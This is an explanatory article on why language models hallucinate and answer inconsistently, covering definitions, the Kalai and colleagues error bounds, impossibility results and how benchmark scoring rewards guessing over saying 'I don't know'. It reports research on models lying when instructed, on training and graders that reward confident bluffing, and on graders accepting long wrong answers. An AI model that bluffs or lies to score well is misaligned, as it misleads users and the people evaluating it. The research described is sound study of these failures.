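# Why language models give false and inconsistent answers, why the causes are hard to trace, and how training and testing reduce them

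## What counts as a hallucination or an inconsistent answer?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese system DeepSeek, answer questions, summarise documents and write code by producing text one small piece at a time. They have two well-known faults. They sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths, which researchers call hallucination. The same model also sometimes gives incompatible answers to the same question, which is inconsistency. The faults overlap, but either can occur without the other.

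On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants "What does PGGB stand for?" for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. One correct answer is PanGenome Graph Builder, genetics software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) wrote to map the variation among many genomes at once and described in *Building pangenome graphs*. Newer models have since overtaken these three, so the answers may not reflect what current models would say.

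### How a model produces an answer

Before a model processes any text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the steps:

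p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Chance comes in at the picking step. Suppose that after "PGGB stands for" a model gives probability 0.5 to "Poly", 0.3 to "Perfect" and 0.2 to "Pan" (invented numbers). Software that always takes the most likely token will start with "Poly" every time, while software that draws in proportion to the probabilities will start with "Pan" one time in five. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the software favors the more likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, "Pan" drops to about one time in ten, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Šekrst (2026) explains in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that higher temperatures make the output more varied by letting through less probable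 tokens.

Once the model has written "Poly", all later probabilities depend on it, and a plausible technical phrase follows easily. The model produces right and wrong expansions through the same calculations, and it doesn't look up the acronym unless the developer has attached a search tool that adds its results to the text.

The probabilities come first from pretraining. The developer runs the model over a very large amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its computation, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, training minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x. The resulting base model is a very powerful autocomplete. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the unfinished sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…", which a base model may well complete with a date, because a date fits there, even if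 that birthday appears nowhere in its training text. For statistical reasons, this can happen even when the training text contains no errors.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of competing answers, and rewards for results such as a correct solution. At this stage, they can try to favour true answers over merely plausible ones. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the ranking doesn't include how much better each is than the next.

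Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The usual comparison is with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that gave every answer 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated if all its answers were wrong, and as badly calibrated as possible if they were all right.

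Abstention means declining to answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more context. For an acronym as obscure as PGGB, a good reply would have been to ask which field it came from. An abstention is neither true nor false, so a model can give fewer wrong answers by abstaining more often, without learning any new facts.

### Hallucination and its neighbours

A hallucination is a plausible false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. This definition leaves open what the statement should be checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how that standard has changed. In work on machine translation around 2019, a hallucination was a translation unrelated to its source. Summarisation researchers then applied the word to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. When people began asking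 models questions without supplying a document, the word came to include false statements about the world.

The two main kinds of hallucination are those that contradict the supplied text or prompt and those that contradict facts about the world. In Šekrst's example of the first kind, an article gives 2019 as the year regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, but a model's summary of it gives 2021. The PGGB answers are of the second kind. Claude's answer arguably belongs to both, since the name it gave has no word beginning with B and so also fits badly with the prompt.

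Researchers call a statement that contradicts the supplied text an "intrinsic" hallucination, and they use this term fairly consistently. The meaning of "extrinsic" hallucination varies more between papers. In older usage, it meant a statement that the source could neither confirm nor refute, and which might well be true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta, redefines it as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data.

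A sentence can also meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true of the world but is still a hallucination, because the question was about the document.

Liu and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity with a formal scheme. Under it, anyone who reports a hallucination should specify a reference world W (what counts as true), a view V (how much of W was available to the model) and a conflict policy P (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). The scheme splits an answer y to an input x into a set of claims C(y) and gives each claim c a truth status T(x, c) of true, false or unknown. The answer hallucinates if and only if at least one claim in C(y) is false. For the bare PGGB question,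 W is the way people actually use the acronym, and the prompt contains none of it. If the user had pasted in a spy novel where PGGB is a police bureau, P would have to specify whether the novel's meaning or the genetics meaning counts as true.

Readers can learn little from a claim that a technique cuts hallucinations by 40% unless they know W, because a model can become more faithful to documents while becoming less accurate about the world. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) tests both kinds of error, using one set of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents and three tasks in which the answer must come from training.

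Lying is one of several other faults that produce false sentences. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, reserve the word for cases in which a model "knowingly" produces a falsehood to serve some further aim, such as selling a product. In practice, they compare how often a model errs when asked plainly with how often it errs under an instruction or incentive to mislead. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, they chose questions that it rarely got wrong when asked plainly and almost always got wrong when told to lie. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text), its rate of false answers when told to lie fell to its ordinary error rate. So, at least in this model, lying on instruction relied on attention heads that ordinary errors did not. By this test, the PGGB answers would count as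 lies only if the same assistants gave the right expansion when they had no instruction or incentive to mislead.

An outdated answer is harder to classify. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, a model whose training data end in September 2023 will name Tokyo, which was right until Paris hosted the Games in 2024. Bang and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with what the model learned. Under the scheme of Liu and colleagues, it would count if W were today's world. The distinction is useful in practice because fresh data or a web search fixes an outdated answer, whereas a model with no source at hand should abstain rather than invent an acronym.

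A model can also make a reasoning error, where it has the facts right but gets a later step wrong. For example, it might expand PGGB correctly and then state that the name has four words, because the acronym has four letters. The name has three words, since "PanGenome" supplies two of the letters. The distinction between reasoning errors and hallucinations is not sharp. Kalai and colleagues count miscounting the letters in a word as a hallucination, and attribute it to models processing tokens rather than letters.

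Liu and colleagues would also exclude cases where training has rewarded confident answers despite uncertainty, keeping "hallucination" for errors in a model's internal picture of the world. But their formal test cannot distinguish the two, because it is based only on the claims in the output. A model that has firmly stored a false expansion of PGGB and a model trained to bluff could produce the same sentence, so someone who sees only the answer can apply only the broader definition.

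### Inconsistency, and why it is a separate fault

A model is inconsistent when it gives incompatible answers to the same question, or to questions that should have the same answer. The three PGGB answers do not show inconsistency, because they came from three different models and Kalai and colleagues report only one answer from each. To test for it, someone would have to ask one model the question several times.

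Answers that differ only in wording, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", are not inconsistent either. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) treat two answers as the same when each entails the other. This rule mostly matches common sense, but there are exceptions. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The rule counted these as different answers, although few people would call them incompatible.

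Stability and truth are independent of each other. The table imagines one assistant that gets the PGGB question ten times.

| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer stays the same** | "PanGenome Graph Builder" all ten times | Stable error: "Perfect Guard Group Buy" all ten times |
| **The answer changes** | "PanGenome Graph Builder" on two occasions, something else on the rest | Confabulation: a different invented expansion on most occasions |

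*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly. For each question that a model got wrong at temperature zero, the study drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and recorded a "self-consistent error" if all 16 meant the same thing. Across nine open models of the Qwen and Llama families, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The models date from 2024, and an answer that stayed the same across 15 draws at 0.5 might vary at a higher temperature. Still, the result is a reason not to treat repetition as evidence of truth. The self-consistent errors were also mostly specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error.

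Some changeable answers are true. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the right variant of the KRAS protein (G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D), even though the instructions are identical. A user who got the right answer couldn't tell from it that the next user might get the wrong one.

The same group proposed "confabulation" for answers that are both changeable and false. In neurology, the word refers to invented memories that some patients use to fill gaps, without meaning to deceive anyone. A model's confabulations are similarly arbitrary. Their content depends on details irrelevant to the question, such as the random seed (the number that starts off the software's random draws), so it tends to change when someone asks again. A common misconception learned from the training text, however, comes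 back each time. Farquhar and colleagues think that lumping these together under "hallucination" is unhelpful. For anyone trying to detect errors, they are probably right, since asking twice can expose a confabulation but will usually miss a misconception. Temperature is only one of the things that make answers vary.

### The dispute over the word

Many researchers dislike the term "hallucination". Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that it is inaccurate because a person who hallucinates perceives something wrongly, whereas a language model perceives nothing and produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it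 has intentions. If it has none, it cannot intend to convey truths, and if it has some, they are directed by design at producing convincing text. They acknowledge the objection that a rock is equally indifferent to truth but does not bullshit, and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, and that none of these metaphors from human mental life helps anyone understand a chatbot's factual mistakes. Liu and colleagues answer that, in practice, the term "hallucination" is too entrenched to replace.

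Renaming hallucinations would not change any measurement, because a test counts the same wrong answers under any label, but it can change the remedy people expect and whom they hold responsible. Hicks, Humphries and Slater feared that the word "hallucination" would suggest connecting the model to real sources as a cure, which in their judgement had already failed. That objection now looks weaker, because Liu and colleagues report that retrieving documents substantially reduces false answers to factual questions, though it helps less where the answer has to be inferred. The charge that models are indifferent to truth also fits pretraining, which rewards only likely text, better than it fits post-training, where developers can reward correct answers directly. The worry about responsibility has held up better, because "the model hallucinated" makes a wrong answer sound like something that happened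 to the software, when a company chose the training and released the product.

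## Why does learning from text produce falsehoods even when the text is true?

Errors in the training text cause some hallucinations, but a base model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from were true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; revised version published in *Nature*, April 2026) gives a mathematical argument for this. It compares writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Writing is at least as hard, because a model that writes only valid texts has in effect separated them from the invalid ones. So where the training text provides no way to tell which texts are valid, the model will also write falsehoods.

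### From judging texts to writing them

The theory starts with a set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish. Each text is either valid or an error, and for hallucinations an error is any text that contains at least one falsehood. V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. For one person's birthday (ignoring 29 February), V contains the correct date and "I don't know", and E contains the 364 wrong dates.

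The training text comes from a probability distribution p, which assigns zero probability to the set of errors, E. Pretraining produces a distribution p̂ that approximates p. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E.

Any such model can double as a judge. Given a text x, the judge takes p̂(x), the probability that the model would write x, and accepts the text as valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|. Otherwise it rejects the text. An exam for this judge draws half of its texts from p, so that they are all valid, and the other half from E, with every error equally likely. The share of exam texts that the judge gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any model,

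err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the calibration gap, which is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and p give to the texts the model's judge accepts.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the exam, so err_iiv is 1/2. Since the judge accepts nothing, δ is zero. The theorem then gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

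The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a judge can make. The judge accepts a falsehood only if the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|. That falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the exam, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

If the judge rejects true texts, the argument relies on calibration. Suppose the rejected true texts make up 20% of the training distribution, and hence 10% of the exam. A calibrated model also gives 20% of its probability to texts that the judge rejects. But each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. Nearly all of the 20% must therefore go to falsehoods, which is again twice the judge's 10% error rate on the exam.

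Pretraining itself tends to make δ small. Suppose the accepted texts make up 70% of the training distribution but the model gives them only 60%. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor, and rescaling so that everything still adds up to one, would lower the training loss (the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text). Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, write this out. If T is the group of accepted texts and the factor is 1 + α, the loss becomes

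L(α) = L(0) − p(T) log(1 + α) + log(1 + α p̂(T))

At α = 0, this curve has slope p̂(T) − p(T), whose magnitude is δ. A model with a sizeable δ has therefore not reached a minimum of the loss, and more training should shrink δ if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint in the preprint, fit this picture. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

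Some models never err, and the theorem must be consistent with them. One is a model that always writes "I don't know". Horokh and Rizzo point out that its δ is close to one, because it constantly uses a phrase rare in the training text. Another is a model that only repeats its training examples. If those examples cover 80% of the training distribution, the model gives them 100% of its probability, so δ is 0.2. This cancels the 0.2 from the true texts that its judge wrongly rejects. A perfect copy of p would also make no errors, but learning it would take a prohibitive amount of text.

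### Facts that follow no pattern

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, so it rarely misjudges whether a word is spelled correctly. To quantify errors on facts without such patterns, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Under this assumption, learning one person's birthday does not help a model predict anyone else's.

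The error rate now depends on how many facts the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of quantity, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on the frequencies of species. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of its species in the net. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20/100. For text, the corresponding figure is the singleton rate, sr, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. It estimates how often a new question will be about a fact missing from the data. A model can memorise the facts that appear once, so those facts need not cause errors themselves.

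In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues use a neat trick to get from unseen facts to errors. The training data contain no trace of the unseen answers, so one can imagine that nature picks them only after training has finished. By then the judge's verdict on every candidate answer is fixed. Whatever those verdicts are, the judge will on average be wrong on half of the exam's weight for these questions. Doubling that half, as the first theorem does, gives back the whole share of unseen facts, which is close to sr. The result is that any training method using N examples gives, with a probability of at least 99%,

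err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Take birthdays, with 364 wrong dates each, 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The third is (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000, or 0.0146. So the model must give a wrong date at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 18% of the time. With less data, the third term quickly eats up the guarantee:

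| Training examples (N) | Third term | Lowest possible error rate at sr = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | no guarantee |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

Below about 330,000 training examples, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model will make errors, but models trained on less data don't necessarily make fewer errors.

The singleton rate is a lower bound on a calibrated model's error rate, and with enough data a model can come close to it. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it abstains as often as people do in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. With the same 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%. This also suggests why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough. People write it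 when they lack a fact themselves, and a calibrated model reproduces how often they write it, which may not match how often the model lacks the fact.

The theorem assumes that the training data consists of questions and answers drawn from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and argue that one should expect even more errors when it fails. The error rate is an average over questions, so it will be low wherever people mostly ask about well-documented facts. For national capitals, the singleton rate is about zero, so the bound does not imply any errors, and models rarely get them wrong.

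Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models simple enough to control. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year) and varied how often the facts repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate increased roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The theory allows a hallucination rate below the singleton rate because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also grew. Four small transformer models that they trained further on synthetic biographies also hallucinated less when fewer facts were singletons.

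They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some of the training examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. This is consistent with the theory, since a larger δ lowers the floor, but the theory doesn't predict the size of the effect. The finding may not carry over to current assistants, whose design is closer to the decoder-only GPT-2 than to T5. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%.

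These experiments support the trend more than the bound itself. With 10,000 examples, the 2026 version of the bound guarantees nothing unless more than 90% of them are singletons, and Miao and Kearns say they use the 2024 version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, as a guide and do not strictly test it. The paper's two reviewers, listed by initials and employer, also appear to be Kalai and Vempala, which would make the experiments a less independent check.

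### Causes other than missing facts

The singleton bound doesn't easily explain invented references. Academics publicise their work, so a typical paper appears on its author's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that a low singleton rate only makes the lower bound weak, and doesn't guarantee few errors. They suggest that the fault may lie in how a neural network stores titles, which is less reliable than a database built from the same training data. That is plausible, but they don't test it. The PGGB answers may be another case that the bound doesn't easily explain, because the software has a published paper and its name is unlikely to be a singleton.

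The second general cause in the theory is a model whose design does not suit the task. In the 1980s and 1990s, many systems used trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of…" or "He lost it and was completely out of…", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two prompts are equally common and these are the only options, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

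Newer models had similar trouble counting letters. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. Such models receive the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, and nothing in the token "EEP" shows how it is spelled. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. R1 probably had similar training data, so the difficulty came from how the word was represented, not from a missing fact. These tests date from May 2025 and are a poor guide to current models.

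The preprint lists three further causes:

- Training text contains mistakes, and base models repeat them. Post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.
- Some questions differ from anything common in the training text. "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" resembles a familiar question about which material is heavier, and the resemblance can lead a model to the wrong answer.
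- Some questions are too hard to compute. If nobody can feasibly decrypt a message without the key, neither can a model, and any specific answer it gives will almost certainly be wrong.

The first theorem still applies in all these cases, because a model that cannot judge answers to such questions will also write wrong ones. But the theorem gives no error rate until someone has measured how often the model misjudges answers.

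A model can also store a fact and fail to use it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 2,925 questions to distinguish this failure from missing knowledge. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds one fact that rules one of them out. A simple example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. Two further questions check whether the model has the facts it needs about each candidate.

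Models from four families, given only the two scientists' names and no web search, answered between 2.5% and 37.2% of the questions incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, answered both of the separate questions correctly in 76% of cases but still picked the wrong scientist in 19% of those, which accounted for 61% of its errors. No model had more than 5.5% of its errors on questions where it got both separate facts wrong. When Hu and colleagues put profiles of both scientists in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

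Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcuts, meaning associations so frequent in the training text that they override the decisive fact. In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, so a general preference for famous scientists does not explain the errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are narrower, such as a link between a person and a particular award or institution. This remains a guess because they had no access to the training data.

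A second test used 500 everyday choices similar to deciding whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where you have to drive because the car needs to be there. Error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%, even though the prompts included the constraint that determined the right answer. Many people would call these reasoning errors rather than hallucinations.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different situations. Miao and Kearns trained models on facts with no pattern and let them write freely, which is where missing knowledge should matter most. Hu and colleagues made models choose between two named options on questions designed to mislead, and explicitly excluded cases where a model invents freely or fails to abstain. Hu and colleagues' results show that ignorance is not the only cause of false answers, but they can't show how common each cause is in ordinary use.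 Finding out what happens inside a model in either case requires different methods.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim that hallucination is inevitable, but they prove different things. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the most sweeping claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They model the truth as a function f that gives every question s exactly one correct answer, f(s), and they assume a computer could calculate f. They say a model hallucinates if, however many examples it trains on, it still answers at least one question s differently from f(s).

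The proof is a version of Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. We number all the models in some computable list, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number all the questions. We define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong. If the right answer to question n instead differs from the answers of models 1 through n, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. The list can include every language model in use, and a similar construction works against any single computable model.

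The proof starts with a set of models and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. It shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, which is much weaker than showing that every model must be wrong about this one. Xu and colleagues apply the result to the real world by saying that their formal world is part of it. That works for certain problems in mathematics and logic, where the truth is fixed and the computation is provably too long or impossible. They give the example of statements about adding and comparing whole numbers, where the time needed to decide whether a statement is true can grow doubly exponentially with its length. The argument doesn't work for questions about birthdays, which could be answered from a lookup table.

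A model can also fail on infinitely many questions without failing often, as Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. For example, a model could be right about every question shorter than a novel and wrong about every longer one. It would err on infinitely many inputs, but hardly any user would notice.

Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although they add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world. They also concede that their main theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from elsewhere, such as a database or a search engine.

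Other research examines what a model must give up to avoid falsehoods. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a "language" as any infinite set of texts, which can be thought of as all the valid statements. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known, possibly infinite, list and reveals its texts one by one. The generator must keep producing new texts from that language without being told whether it has succeeded. The paper proves that for every such list, there is a generator that produces only valid texts after some finite time. The proof makes no assumptions about probabilities and sets no limit on computing power.

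Avoiding invalid strings in this way reduces the variety of the output. Suppose the list holds only two languages: all strings of letters, and the strings of even length. As long as the generator has seen only even-length strings, it can safely produce more of them, since they are valid in both languages. But if the true language is the larger one, the generator is leaving out all the odd-length strings. The first odd-length string it sees will show that the larger language is the true one. If the list is infinite, however, the generator may never be able to identify the true language, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method can restrict its output to an ever smaller part of that language.

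Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for most interesting lists. They replace the adversary with random samples and require the generator to be valid and to have breadth, meaning that it can produce every valid text it has not yet seen. These two requirements conflict for every list from which no learner could eventually identify the true language. The result applies to any generator that writes one token at a time, including today's language models. They define "hallucination" more narrowly than Xu and colleagues do, excluding miscalculations and errors copied from the training data.

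No user needs a model that can produce every true sentence. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) showed that the conflict between breadth and avoiding errors is less severe if the generator only has to cover some positive fraction of the language. According to *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), a generator that eventually stops making errors can always cover half of the language, counted along a ranked list of its texts. The guarantee stops at half largely because the generator produces one text for each text the adversary reveals and may not use any already revealed, so the adversary can claim about half of them first. Under a stricter measure that requires coverage in every large region of the language, some lists reduce the guaranteed coverage to zero, which would correspond to a model that never errs but can produce almost nothing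 on some topics.

These impossibility results also assume that the generator sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for any countable list, a generator can achieve both validity and full breadth if it also sees examples labelled as invalid. Pretraining supplies no such labels, but post-training can, through ratings and rewards. This is encouraging, but the result assumes unlimited data and doesn't establish how much feedback a real model would need.

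Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They imagine a system that looks up answers in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, and although their theorem implies that it must be badly calibrated as a model of text, that would not matter to users. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models that match the statistics of their training text but cannot tell its truths from plausible falsehoods.

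The reply refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. It is less reassuring about general assistants, because the imagined system avoids hallucinating only by being nearly useless. An assistant that answers open-ended questions needs some signal of which answers it is likely to get wrong, so that it can abstain on those. It also needs training that rewards it for acting on that signal, but the usual ways of scoring models reward guessing instead.

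## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that doesn't know the answer therefore loses no points by guessing and may gain one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a school exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, where a student who leaves a question blank gives up a chance of a point. Base models fill gaps with plausible inventions, and post-training could in principle stop this. Kalai and colleagues argue that it only partly succeeds because developers choose models, data and training methods by scores that reward guessing.

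### The arithmetic of a guess

Under right-or-wrong scoring, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while an abstention scores zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even the one chance in 365 of a random guess at a birthday. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

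A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If an error costs L points, a guess has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If errors carry no penalty, a model that is 40% sure of its answer earns 0.4 points on average by guessing. If an error loses one point, the average falls to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. In general, a penalty of L = t/(1 − t) points per error makes guessing worthwhile only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above t.

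| Confidence threshold (t) | Penalty for an error (L) | Expected score from guessing when 40% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and zero for an error. If an abstention earns 0.75, answering is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in automatic recognition as early as 1970, and several exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers.

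A model can score higher on accuracy by guessing when another model would abstain. Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy favors o4-mini, but with one point off for each error, it averages −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini averages −0.05. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its accuracy had been lower because it abstained more often.

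In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark usually affects a model only through what developers do with the score. But one common training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses the same scoring directly. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes this method as the standard way to train reasoning models. The model attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded only for correct answers. An abstention therefore earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a lucky guess earns the full reward and becomes more likely next time.

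### What popular benchmarks reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks scored models for declining to answer. They chose benchmarks from two leaderboards that combine existing tests (HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard) and added SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, a patch that fails and a statement that the model could not find a fix both score zero.

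The exception was WildBench, in which a second model grades answers to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. But the grader is told to give an unhelpful answer 3 or 4 and a "fair" answer with some factual errors or hallucinations 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may well score lower than a partly invented answer. Model graders also sometimes accept long, incorrect answers, even in mathematics, which rewards bluffing.

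The survey is small and covers only the most prominent tests. One of its nine benchmarks, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, so abstention hardly comes up. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and some do reward abstention. For example, a test of social bias describes two people running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Still, the surveyed benchmarks were the ones developers cared about, and Google and OpenAI both published their own models' results on several of them.

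Researchers have built tests specifically for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that more of these would help much, because a model that guesses less may score higher on one such test but lower on all the other benchmarks. They would rather change how the main benchmarks are scored.

### Telling the model the penalty

One proposal is the open rubric, a test question that includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. A prompt might specify that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If errors carry no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess.

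Stating the rule matters because people disagree about the right penalty for a wrong answer. A wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains scores better at some values and a model that often guesses scores better at others, so developers can reasonably object to whichever value the test uses. A single model can do well at every value when the test states the penalty, because it can adjust how often it abstains.

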